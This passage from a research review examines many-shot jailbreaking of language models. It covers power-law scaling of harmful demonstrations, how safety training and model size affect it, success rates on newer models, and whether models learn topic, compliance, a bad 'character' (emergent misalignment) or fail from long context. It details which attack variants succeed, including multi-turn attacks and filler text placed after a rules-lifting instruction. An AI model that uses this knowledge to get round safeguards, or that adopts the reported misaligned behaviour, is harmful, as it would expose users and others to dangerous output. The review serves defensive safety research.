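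In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), the attack success rate also rose with every increase in the number of harmful demonstrations, for all the multimodal models and types of attack tested.

### The power law

Success rates are a poor measure of small changes. Claude 2.0's rate stayed near zero between one and eight demonstrations, so a researcher could not tell from the responses alone whether the examples had any effect. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigns to a particular harmful response, which can rise a great deal before the model produces such a response in a test.

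Nguyen and colleagues found similar evidence when they repeated unchanged requests. Their informal manual review found at least one real success for about 42% of the requests, and they suspect that safety training makes harmful answers unlikely but still possible. They treat this as a hypothesis because repeated sampling also produces more incoherent responses that a judge can mistake for successes.

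Anil and colleagues found that the probability follows a simple formula called a power law:

E[−log P(harmful response | n demonstrations)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The symbols have the following meanings:

- n is the number of harmful demonstrations.
- P is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful response after n demonstrations. Its negative logarithm, −log P, is 0 when the response is certain and grows as the response becomes less likely.
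- E is the average over many harmful requests.
- C sets the height of the curve. If K is 0, C is the value after one demonstration.
- α, the exponent, determines how quickly additional demonstrations bring the value down.
- K is the floor that the value approaches as the number of demonstrations grows without limit.

A lower value on the left side of the equation means the harmful response is more likely. If K is 0, taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line with slope −α, so it is easy to check on a graph whether the law holds.

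The table below uses invented numbers to show how C and α differ. Each cell gives the negative log-probability for K = 0 and then the probability, which is e raised to minus that value.

| n | C = 4, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 4, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (1.8%) | 8 (0.03%) | 4 (1.8%) |
| 16 | 1 (37%) | 2 (14%) | 2 (14%) |
| 64 | 0.5 (61%) | 1 (37%) | 1.41 (24%) |
| 256 | 0.25 (78%) | 0.5 (61%) | 1 (37%) |

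In the first column, each fourfold increase in the number of demonstrations halves the negative log-probability. Doubling C from 4 to 8 makes the harmful response much less likely after one demonstration, but the attacker can still reach any given negative log-probability by using four times as many demonstrations. A value of 1 takes 64 demonstrations instead of 16, and a value of 0.5 takes 256 instead of 64. Reaching a value L takes n = (C/L)^(1/α) demonstrations, so doubling C multiplies the number by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5.

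Lowering α weakens the attack more in long prompts. With C = 4 and α = 0.25, reaching a value of 1 takes 256 demonstrations instead of 16, and the gap widens for values below 1. If α were 0, extra demonstrations would have no effect. A high K would also limit the attack at any prompt length. With K = 1, the probability in this example could never exceed 37%.

The example also shows why a success rate can seem to jump from zero even though the underlying curve is smooth. In the column for C = 8, a test with 256 requests would probably find no harmful responses after one demonstration and about 35 after sixteen.

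The formula predicts the probability of one exact text, which may be hundreds of tokens long and is always very unlikely as a whole. An attack succeeds if the model writes any of the many texts that a judge would count as harmful, so the formula does not directly predict an attack success rate. It is more useful for comparing models or training methods on the same responses.

The power law also fails when there are no demonstrations, because n^(−α) is infinite at n = 0. Anil and colleagues tried a variant with an extra constant n_c, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which equals C + K at n = 0. It fit better when there were few examples, though an additional constant always makes a formula easier to fit. Other researchers prefer a different kind of formula, such as Arora and colleagues' Bayesian law.

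In one part of the study, Anil and colleagues used the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0 to measure learning from examples on six harmless tasks, including trivia and commonsense questions. Performance again followed power laws. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. If so, it would be hard to prevent the attack without also making the model worse at learning from useful examples. The evidence is only suggestive, because curves of the same shape can have different causes. But it gives reason to expect that a base model's safe behavior will weaken gradually as harmful examples accumulate if that behavior comes from a safety prompt, since it then also relies on in-context learning.

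### What safety training changes

Anil and colleagues measured the curve at several points during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores for its own answers. Both aimed to produce a generally helpful and harmless assistant. As training went on, harmful responses became less likely at small numbers of demonstrations, meaning their negative log-probability rose. But additional demonstrations still lowered the negative log-probability about as fast as before.

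Training raised C in the formula and did not reduce α. The paper is inconsistent about this, since the "intercept" of the curve rises with training in the text but falls in a figure caption. The direction is clear from the negative log-probability, which rose with training. A higher value is safer, and harmful examples could bring it back down.

This kind of protection can still help a lot. The required number of demonstrations grows with C^(1/α), so increasing the natural logarithm of C by 1 multiplies that number by e^(1/α), or about 7 when α is 0.5. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a service that limits input length. They are less confident that it will last, because other jailbreaks can lower the curve again. When they combined many-shot jailbreaking with other attacks on HarmBench, the success rate on Claude 2.0 rose from 31% to around 40%.

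A base model without a safety prompt has had no training to raise C. That would explain why a few harmful demonstrations were enough for Wang and colleagues, while Claude 2.0 withstood a dozen. A safety prompt presumably makes harmful answers less likely at the start, as refusal training does. None of these experiments shows whether it also changes how quickly harmful examples take effect. This matters to operators because a longer list of examples could overcome a prompt that changes only the starting point.

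### Training against the attack itself

General safety training might fail to change α because it includes no examples of the attack. To test this, Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model on prompts with one to ten demonstrations, some with harmful answers and some with harmless ones. The final answer was always harmless. They then measured the model's responses to prompts with up to 30 demonstrations.

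The training again raised the negative log-probability of harmful responses without making the curve much flatter. The model was safer at any given number of harmful examples, but adding more still made harmful responses more likely. Harmless examples, by contrast, stopped making harmless answers more likely after enough training, apparently because the model had already learned to give such answers without them. If this holds more widely, safe demonstrations may add little to a model trained this way, even though harmful ones still work.

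Reinforcement learning gave a similar result for harmful examples. The researchers started from a smaller version of Claude 2.0 that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. They replaced the usual harmful requests in its training with many-shot attacks of up to ten demonstrations, and a scoring model penalized harmful answers. The negative log-probability rose and the exponent stayed about the same. Changing the share of these attacks in the training data, up to half, made no qualitative difference.

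Reinforcement learning also tends to change how concentrated a model's probabilities are, which could have raised the negative log-probability without making the model safer. The researchers checked this by adjusting the randomness of Claude 2.0's predictions, but the effect was much too small to explain the rise.

According to Anthropic's summary, the training delayed the attack, which needed more examples but eventually worked. The results support this well for the training the team tried, but they are weaker evidence against training in general, because the model saw at most ten demonstrations in training and the attack can use hundreds. Training on much longer attacks might flatten the curve. Anil and colleagues do not rule out a qualitatively different method, but they expect it would be difficult to make one work without side effects.

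Two more recent training methods, MTSA and MUSE, more than halved the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking in tests on HarmBench. Both fine-tune a model to stay safe over several turns of conversation. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared them on two safety-trained models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate fell from 63.5% to 28.0% with MTSA and 25.0% with MUSE. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 39.5% to 16.5% with MTSA and 14.5% with MUSE.

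These results compare the models at a single length of attack, so they could reflect a higher C, a lower α or both. Researchers would have to repeat the measurement with increasing numbers of demonstrations to tell which. Training with MUSE also raised the share of XSTest's harmless requests, which only sound dangerous, that Llama refused from 9% to 28%.

### Model size

Anil and colleagues also attacked models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. Larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of a harmful response. With C = 4 and K = 0, for example, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 halves the number of examples needed to reach a value of 0.5, from 64 to 32.

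Anthropic's summary attributes this to in-context learning, which larger models tend to do better on at least some tasks. The ability that lets a model learn a new format or a translation task from examples would then also make larger models quicker to learn harmful behavior.

Results in the paper's appendix complicate this account. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula with the same exponent at every size closely fit the results on two harmless tests, one on truthfulness and one on school mathematics. In that formula, larger models do better because their floor is lower, not because they learn faster from each example. But the formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions. Under either account, larger models reached the same value with fewer examples, but whether they learn faster depends on the task and the formula.

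Comparisons between different companies' models can't settle whether larger models learn faster from harmful examples, because those models differ in training as well as size. The results of Wei and colleagues are compatible with that idea, though. As the number of examples increased from five to fifteen, GPT-4's success rate on AdvBench rose from 1% to 79%, while that of the much smaller Qwen model rose from 43% to 55%. GPT-4 may have had both stronger refusal training and a better ability to learn from examples, which would explain its low starting point and steep rise.

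For base models, faster learning would not necessarily help the attacker, since URIAL also worked better on the larger Llama 2 models. The outcome would depend on the number and position of the safe and harmful examples in the context.

### Rates on newer models

Chen and colleagues also report the attack's success rates on newer safety-trained models without any added defense. They judged responses with LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier from Meta, and checked that it labeled every demonstration unsafe. The table gives the success rates in percent and includes a stronger, optimized variant of many-shot jailbreaking.

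| Model | HarmBench | HarmBench, optimized | AdvBench | AdvBench, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5 | 68.0 | 74.8 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5 | 44.0 | 43.5 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 10.6 |

Chen and colleagues label these as results for 32 demonstrations. But elsewhere they report 63.5% as Llama's peak, at 64 demonstrations, and 39.5% as Qwen's rate at 256, up from 22.0% at 32. So these two figures seem to be each model's highest rate over a range of demonstration counts. If the same is true of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, their rates at 32 demonstrations could be somewhat below 10%.

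Claude 2.0 averaged a 10.5% success rate at 32 demonstrations in 2024, so a rate of about 10% at that number would not by itself show progress. Longer attacks are more informative. With 256 demonstrations, the success rate was 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller relative of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weights model. The rates on both newer models still rose with the number of demonstrations, but Claude 2.0 had reached 59% with only 205.

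Differences between the experiments may explain part of this gap. After Chen and colleagues added a short defensive example, their prompts for GPT-4o averaged 2,649 tokens. If those prompts held 32 demonstrations, the demonstrations averaged at most about 80 tokens each, compared with about 340 in the study by Anil and colleagues. Because examples vary this much in length, 256 short ones may be a weaker attack than 205 long ones. The requests and judges also differed. A company that offers a model as a service can also screen or modify prompts before the model receives them, as Anthropic reports doing after it discovered the attack. A low rate for such a service therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model itself has become less sensitive to examples.

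Contrary to the expected pattern, the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined beyond 64 demonstrations, possibly because a small model handles very long prompts less well and produces more irrelevant or incoherent answers. The decline does not contradict the power law, which describes the probability of particular responses, not a judge's verdicts. Testing only at the maximum length would have understated this model's vulnerability.

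The optimized variant raised the AdvBench rate on Llama from 74.8% to 96.0% but made little difference on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two attacks that develop a harmful request over several turns of conversation worked much better on those two models, succeeding in 46% to 100% of cases on GPT-4o and 36% to 96% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' resistance to a long list of harmful examples therefore did not extend to these multi-turn attacks.

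GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer current, and testing newer models with other attacks is a poor substitute for many-shot tests. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three newer safety-trained Claude models with several kinds of attack and counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judges agreed. A single persuasive message succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. The strongest attack varied by model, and neither version number nor age predicted which model was safest. A newer model could therefore be more or less resistant to harmful examples than GPT-4o, and a test would need to cover several prompt lengths to show how quickly its resistance declines.

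## What a model picks up from harmful examples

A list of harmful demonstrations could make a model answer the next harmful request for several reasons. The examples deal with a harmful subject, they show an assistant that complies every time, they suggest that this assistant is the kind of character who gives bad answers, and they make the prompt longer. Each explanation predicts a different result when a researcher changes the examples:

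| What might matter | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The harmful topic | Examples work only if they come from the same subject area as the final request. |
| A habit of complying | Harmless questions with helpful answers work as well as harmful ones. |
| A character who gives bad answers | Bad advice on one subject leads to bad answers on unrelated, harmless questions. |
| The length of the context | Any text of the same length works, even meaningless text. |

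More than one of these can be true of the same model. Nearly all the tests used safety-trained models.

### The harmful topic

Anil and colleagues tested the topic explanation on the safety-trained model Claude 2.0, with final requests about deception. The attack failed when all the demonstrations came from the discrimination category, but demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations about deception. An attacker therefore doesn't need examples of the information they want. The researchers suggest that a long and varied enough set of examples might work for any request.

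Deception was a favorable case. In the paper's appendix, the team repeated the test for all four categories, each time leaving out the category of the final request. This lowered the success rate in most categories, but the rate still rose steadily with the number of demonstrations. In a separate test on HarmBench requests, demonstrations from the same category as the request also helped, mostly when there were few of them. Topic therefore has some effect on Claude 2.0, but a varied set of examples can largely make up for a mismatch.

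The failure of the discrimination examples is harder to interpret. They may have failed because they were all alike, or because discriminatory opinions are a poor model for the practical instructions that many harmful requests ask for. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for the second explanation. The researchers filled prompts of about 128,000 tokens with harmful examples from one of six topics and tested 50 harmful requests. On the safety-trained Llama-3.1-70B, examples about discrimination succeeded 43% of the time, while the other five topics ranged from 78% to 100%. A mixed set reached 85%, so variety gave no clear advantage.

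Kim and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those on Claude 2.0 because they took examples from public datasets, whereas Anil's team generated new ones. Unlike Anil's team, Kim's team began its prompts by telling the model that its safety rules no longer applied, which could have made the examples matter less.

### A habit of complying

If topic matters little, the model may simply be copying an assistant that says yes. Dai and Patel, two researchers at the US bank Capital One, tested this by mixing harmful demonstrations with harmless ones, which pair an ordinary request with a helpful answer. (Harmless demonstrations are different from safe demonstrations, which show a refusal.) With N_h harmful and N_b harmless demonstrations in the prompt, they compared three hypotheses about the probability P that the model complies with a harmful request:

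- Under the total-count hypothesis, P depends only on N_b + N_h. The model learns that the assistant complies, and both kinds of example teach this equally well.
- Under the harmful-count hypothesis, P depends only on N_h. A safety-trained model already answers harmless questions, so seeing more of them tells it nothing new.
- Under the joint-count hypothesis, P depends on both numbers separately. Harmless examples can then raise harmful compliance, which the paper calls amplification, or lower it, which it calls dilution.

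The study tested four safety-trained models on 1,404 harmful requests from three benchmarks, with the demonstrations formatted as earlier conversation turns. A classifier identified refusals, and every other response counted as compliance, so the compliance rates don't measure how useful or dangerous the answers were.

To test the total-count hypothesis, the researchers fixed the total number of examples at values between 4 and 128 and varied the harmful share. On Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, which rules out the hypothesis for those models. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the mix of examples had little effect. The differences were small but statistically significant at most totals, and none were significant when the harmless examples were harmful requests rewritten to be innocent. The evidence against the hypothesis is therefore weak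 for that model.

The researchers then kept the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32, added harmless ones, and fitted this formula:

log(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of compliance. A positive β₂ means amplification, a negative one means dilution, and a value near zero supports the harmful-count hypothesis. The table's last column converts β₂ into the factor by which 31 harmless examples multiply the odds, assuming natural logarithms.

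| Model | Compliance with no examples | β₂ | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 |

Thirty-one harmless examples roughly halve the odds of harmful compliance on Llama and Gemma. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no examples. The harmless examples came first in the prompt, so their effect does not come from separating the harmful examples from the final request. The amplification on GPT-OSS-20B is statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

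When the researchers varied the share of harmful examples, they found similar trends with harmless examples from other sources. One set consisted of innocent questions that sound dangerous, and another kept the sentence structure of the harmful requests. The difference therefore seems to come from the assistant answering a request it should have refused, rather than from the subject or wording of the examples.

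#### The effect of preference optimization

OLMo's developers publish intermediate versions of the model, so Dai and Patel could repeat the test at three stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, so 31 harmless examples multiplied the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.4. β₂ was −0.011, no longer distinguishable from zero, after the next stage, direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. A final stage of reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall but left β₂ almost unchanged.

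For OLMo, then, a general habit of complying did play a part early in training, but not after preference optimization. Dai and Patel call preference optimization the critical stage, but their evidence comes from one sequence of checkpoints, and another developer's preference data might have a different effect. They also leave open whether the model's internal representations of helpfulness and harmful compliance separated.

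#### Copying the form of an answer

The study also measured whether models copied the format of the example answers, separately from whether they complied. Every example answer began with the same few words, either a neutral label or a cheerful offer to help. Llama used the neutral label in 86.9% of its refusals and the offer to help in 51.5%, so it had clearly picked up the format even when it refused. Gemma used the offer to help in 52.1% of its compliant answers but in only 0.1% of its refusals.

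Opening the examples with an agreeable offer raised compliance by 9 to 16 points on Llama and OLMo. On Gemma it lowered compliance by 19 to 23 points, perhaps because the offer made the examples look more like an attack.

### A character who gives bad answers

Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples make Llama and Gemma safer because they portray a helpful and harmless assistant. Harmful examples might then portray a careless or malicious one. Unlike the other explanations, this one implies that the model should also give bad answers to harmless questions on other subjects.

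Researchers first saw this kind of spread, known as emergent misalignment, after fine-tuning models on a narrow type of bad behavior. Afonin and colleagues later showed that examples in the prompt can produce it without changing the weights. They attribute it to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling models to prioritize the context increased the misalignment.

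Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, measured how harmful examples affect Google's safety-trained Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They put eight examples of reckless advice in the prompt, either about money or about extreme sports, and then asked 64 questions, many of them open-ended and about the model's values, wishes and opinions. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish.

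About 30% of the answers were misaligned after the financial examples and about 32% after the sports examples. The same advice had almost no effect when the prompt presented it as documents to consult. In one answer to a question about feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off the person's existing social support.

Some of the 64 questions dealt with money, physical risk or medical safety, where reckless advice could carry over directly. The researchers therefore removed every question close to the examples' subjects and kept 35. The rates barely changed, at 28.6% for finance and 31.4% for sports. Human raters who did not know which prompt had produced an answer found similar rates in a sample from the full set. But only 21 of the 35 questions showed an increase with the financial examples, and 22 with the sports examples. The increase also varied with the choice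 of examples, from 11 to 41 points over the document version across ten sets of financial advice.

Two further results fit the idea that the model picks up a character. Examples that only stated false beliefs, used as a non-harmful comparison, still raised the rate by 16.4 points over the document version. A direct description of the reckless behavior could also replace the examples. Learning only facts about finance or sports would not explain either result.

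Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction following could produce the same results. If the examples amount to an unstated instruction to keep answering in the same way, the model could follow it without representing any particular character. Steering the model's internal activity did not produce the effect, so the study does not identify a mechanism.

Fine-tuning provides stronger evidence of a character-like structure inside a model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) identified a small set of directions in the internal activity of one 14-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. Blocking these directions while fine-tuning the model on bad data reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the identified directions to the model before any such fine-tuning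 raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. But blocking them also removed the narrow behavior the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so its effect was not limited to the spread of misalignment to other subjects. It is unknown whether examples in a prompt activate the same structure.

The effect is also far from universal. On xAI's Grok 4.1, the rate was 10.9 points higher with financial examples than with the document version, and 12.5 points higher with false beliefs. Kimi K2.5 showed a weaker effect, and only for false beliefs, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Liu and colleagues also tried up to 128 examples on open-weight, instruction-tuned Qwen and Mistral models, which mostly refused or became incoherent.

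The number of examples had a different effect here than in many-shot jailbreaking. On Gemini, two to eight financial examples worked best, and longer prompts produced more refusals. A bad character may explain how a few examples change Gemini's answers to harmless questions, but it does not explain why Claude 2.0 needed dozens of examples before it answered harmful questions.

### The length of the context

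Kim and colleagues argue that the length of the context is the main factor in whether an attack succeeds, and that the content of the examples mostly doesn't matter, contrary to what all three explanations so far assume. They tested safety-trained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, which they filled with harmful examples, harmless examples, a single example repeated hundreds of times, essays, or meaningless pseudo-Latin. They measured the attack success rate on 50 requests chosen because the models refused them under ordinary conditions.

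The table gives success rates in percent at the maximum length.

| Content of the prompt | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.1 | 2.0 | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| 512 harmful examples | 84.8 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 4.2 |
| 512 harmless examples | 33.1 | 2.0 | 70.8 | 3.4 |
| One harmless example, 512 times | 84.5 | 0.8 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 76.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
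| Meaningless prose | 95.3 | 5.2 | 18.4 | 7.3 |
| Essays | 14.7 | 0.0 | 67.6 | 8.7 |

On Llama-3.1-70B, meaningless prose was more effective than 512 harmful examples, though it contained no harmful topic, no compliance and no character. The number of examples also made little difference at this length. The success rate was 88.3% with 128 long harmful examples and 80.0% with 2,048 short ones that filled the same space.

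But length alone can't explain the whole table. Essays of the same length had a success rate of only 14.7% on Llama-3.1-70B, and on Qwen2.5-7B they worked much better than meaningless prose. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-72B, no kind of text had much effect at full length. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 512 different harmful examples had a success rate of 31.1%, compared with 0.8% for one harmful example repeated 512 times. With no examples, the rate was about 14%, so repeating one example made the model safer.

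The success rate did not rise steadily with length either. On Llama-3.1-70B, a single harmless example of about 250 tokens raised it from 3% to 83%. An example that short is very unlikely to have strained the model's ability to handle long contexts. The rate stayed above 80% with up to eight harmless examples, fell to zero with 256, and rose to 33% with 512.

#### The added jailbreak instruction

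The early rise more likely came from the instruction at the start of these prompts, which assigned the model a role without safety rules. The instruction rarely worked alone on Llama-3.1-70B, but it became effective when almost any ordinary exchange followed it. The exchange may have made the role seem already accepted, or it may have drawn the model's attention away from the signs of an attack. The study does not distinguish between them.

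All the tests with filler and repetition included this instruction, so they show that irrelevant text can help an existing jailbreak succeed, but not that it weakens refusals by itself. For the harmful examples, Kim's team also ran a version with an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot. Between 256 and 512 examples, the success rate rose from 4% to 78% on Llama-3.1-70B and from 10% to 92% on Qwen2.5-7B. These sudden jumps near the maximum length suggest that the two models' refusals break down there, but only a run with filler and the ordinary instruction could show whether the harmful content was necessary.

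The scoring adds some uncertainty because GPT-4o judged whether the model had accepted or refused each request. GPT-4o was 96% accurate on a sample of ordinary harmful questions and answers, but those may not resemble what a model writes after 128,000 tokens of pseudo-Latin. It could have counted a confused reply as accepting the request.

#### A second kind of failure

Results from other studies make it unlikely that length is the main cause everywhere. Examples about discrimination failed on Claude 2.0, while a varied set worked. In the Capital One study, adding harmless examples lengthened the prompts, which should have raised harmful compliance if only length mattered, but compliance fell on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B.

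The findings on filler are better understood as evidence of a second kind of failure, in which some models stop refusing reliably in certain long contexts or after a jailbreak instruction. This can happen alongside learning from examples, so when a model complies after hundreds of harmful examples, a researcher needs to test harmless text of the same length before attributing the result to the examples' content.

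Kim and colleagues also compared the success rate with the negative log-probability of a harmful response, the quantity in the power law. On Llama-3.1-8B, the negative log-probability fell consistently as they added examples, while the success rate stayed near zero. They take this as a reason to distrust the log-probability measure, because it tends to fall in longer contexts anyway. The drop could also mean that the model was learning from the examples, but not enough to overcome its refusal training.

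### Which explanations fit which models

No single explanation fits every model. The table leaves out models on which the examples had little effect, such as GPT-OSS-20B.

| Safety-trained model | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | Compliance with harmful requests in general, with some effect of topic |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-31B | Compliance with harmful requests, which harmless examples counteract |
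| OLMo-3.1-32B | Compliance with harmful requests, regardless of harmless examples |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.1 | A character who gives bad answers, or an implied instruction to answer badly |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Failure in long contexts and after a jailbreak instruction |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Failure near the maximum length, with a strong effect of content |

Part of the variation may come from the tests themselves, since no study compared all four explanations on the same model. Results for Llama-3.1-8B differed between setups. Harmless examples made it safer in the Capital One study, but in the study by Kim and colleagues, which added a jailbreak instruction, one to eight harmless examples raised the jailbreak's success rate from 2% to between 14% and 22%.

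There is much less evidence for base models. Wang and colleagues' harmful demonstrations also worked on dissimilar requests, so a close match in topic does not seem necessary. Their comparison with plain examples does not settle whether a general habit of answering is enough.

Kim and colleagues ran the only direct comparison of harmful and harmless examples on a base model, Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning. Harmful examples made the model more likely to comply, while it kept resisting after harmless ones. The instruction-tuned version was less vulnerable to harmful examples and more vulnerable to harmless ones. So the content of the examples mattered on this base model, and neither length nor a general habit of complying explains the difference. But the result comes from one small model, and the prompts presumably included the same jailbreak instruction as the study's other tests of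 content.

Dai and Patel leave base models to future work, but these models are worth testing because harmless examples raised harmful compliance on the earliest OLMo checkpoint, the least trained version they compared. If some base models behave the same way, the ordinary questions and answers in a safety prompt could slightly weaken the effect of the refusals in it. The character explanation also remains untested on base models, because Liu and colleagues and Nadaf used only models with further training.

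## Why examples in the prompt shift behavior

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for how examples in a prompt change a model's behavior. One is that the model infers from the examples what kind of text it is continuing, and continues it accordingly. The other is that processing the examples has almost the same effect as briefly fine-tuning the model on them. Each has implications for how many harmful examples it takes to override a safety prompt.

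### Examples as evidence

The inference account treats a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = λ·P_H + (1 − λ)·P_S

P is the probability the model assigns to a text. P_H is a distribution that produces harmful responses, P_S is one that produces safe responses, and λ is the weight on P_H before the model processes any text. As an analogy, a reader might have a transcript by one of two writers, one who complies with harmful requests and one who refuses them. The reader starts by giving the first writer a probability of λ, and each response is evidence about who wrote the transcript.

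The mixture itself assumes very little. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that any model's distribution can take this form, for example by sorting the sources of its training text into two groups. The real content of the account lies in three further assumptions, which Wei and colleagues set out alongside their tests of the in-context attack:

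- **Requests carry no evidence.** P_H and P_S assign the same probability to any request, so only the responses distinguish them.
- **Neither distribution depends on earlier examples.** P_H gives the same response to a request whatever came before it, and so does P_S. Examples can only change the weights on the two distributions.
- **The responses are distinguishable.** The most likely harmful response to a harmful request is more than e^Δ times as probable under P_H as under P_S, for some Δ above 0. The most likely safe response favors P_S by at least as much.

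Δ is the minimum strength of the evidence in one example. If Δ is 1, each harmful example multiplies the odds in favor of P_H by at least 2.7.

Wei and colleagues give every response a risk between 0 and 1, and define the risk of a prompt as the average over the model's possible responses. Their theorem gives a number of harmful examples, k, that is enough to bring the model's risk within ε of the risk under P_H alone:

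k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

For safe examples, 1 − λ replaces λ in the formula, and the model's risk comes within ε of the risk under P_S.

The proof has two steps. First, the gap between the model's risk and the risk under P_H is at most (2/λ)·P_S(prompt)/P_H(prompt). Second, under the three assumptions, each harmful example multiplies that ratio by at most e^(−Δ), so after k examples the gap is at most (2/λ)·e^(−kΔ). Setting this bound equal to ε and solving for k gives the theorem.

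### How many examples the theorem requires

The table uses Δ = 1 and ε = 0.05. Each cell gives the value of the formula and then the number of examples, rounded up.

| λ | Harmful examples | Safe examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 12.90 → 13 | 3.69 → 4 |
| 0.01 | 8.29 → 9 | 3.70 → 4 |
| 0.5 | 4.38 → 5 | 4.38 → 5 |

Reducing λ has a limited effect because it enters through a logarithm. If training made the harmful distribution a hundred times less likely, lowering λ from 0.01 to 0.0001, an attacker would need only four more examples. The strength of the evidence, Δ, matters more. Halving Δ to 0.5 doubles every value in the table, so an attacker facing λ = 0.01 would need 17 harmful examples instead of 9.

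Wei and colleagues use the difference between the two columns to explain why their defense needed only one or two safe examples while their attack needed many more. The direction of the difference is plausible, but the numbers for safe examples are misleading. At λ = 0.01, the model's risk is within 0.01 of the safe level before it reads any examples, so it already meets the target of 0.05. The theorem still gives four safe examples because it provides a sufficient number, not the smallest one. If each example has a strength of exactly 1, calculating the weights directly gives eight harmful examples at λ = 0.01 and three of either kind at λ = 0.5.

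The theorem also doesn't cover the defense's purpose in those tests, which was to counteract jailbreaks written into the request itself. Its first assumption rules out any influence from the request, so the theorem can't explain why such jailbreaks work or how many safe examples would stop them.

### What this implies for base models

A base model has had no training to reduce λ, so its λ is probably much larger than a safety-trained model's, and it should need fewer harmful examples. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that three harmful demonstrations were enough for Llama 2 base models. Safe examples should also matter more for a base model, since at λ = 0.5 the two distributions start with equal weight.

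Nobody has measured λ for a base model directly. The base models that Kissane and colleagues tested refused 48% of harmful requests on average, which would put λ near 0.5 if every other response were harmful. But base models also often give irrelevant responses, which a mixture of harmful and safe responses does not include. Examples also teach a base model the question-and-answer format. The second assumption, that P_H and P_S do not change with the context, excludes this kind of learning.

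In this account, a safety prompt is evidence for P_S. It lowers the weight on P_H that an attacker starts from, but leaves λ unchanged, because λ describes the model before it reads anything. Refusal training also lowers the starting weight, by reducing λ. Neither would change how much each additional harmful example counts. This roughly matches what Anil and colleagues found for safety training, but it is untested for safety prompts.

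### Prompts with both kinds of example

The same reasoning gives a formula for a prompt that contains safe and harmful examples together. Let w be the weight on P_H after the model has read the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence,

w/(1 − w) = [λ/(1 − λ)] · [P_H(prompt)/P_S(prompt)]

The probability of the prompt is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before. The requests cancel because both distributions assign them the same probability. Each response aᵢ depends only on its own request qᵢ, by the second assumption. Taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum:

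ln(w/(1 − w)) = ln(λ/(1 − λ)) + Σ ln[P_H(aᵢ|qᵢ)/P_S(aᵢ|qᵢ)]

The left side is the log-odds of the harmful distribution. Every harmful example adds more than Δ to it, and every safe example subtracts more than Δ. If all examples have a strength of exactly Δ, a prompt with h harmful and s safe examples gives

ln(w/(1 − w)) = ln(λ/(1 − λ)) + Δ(h − s)

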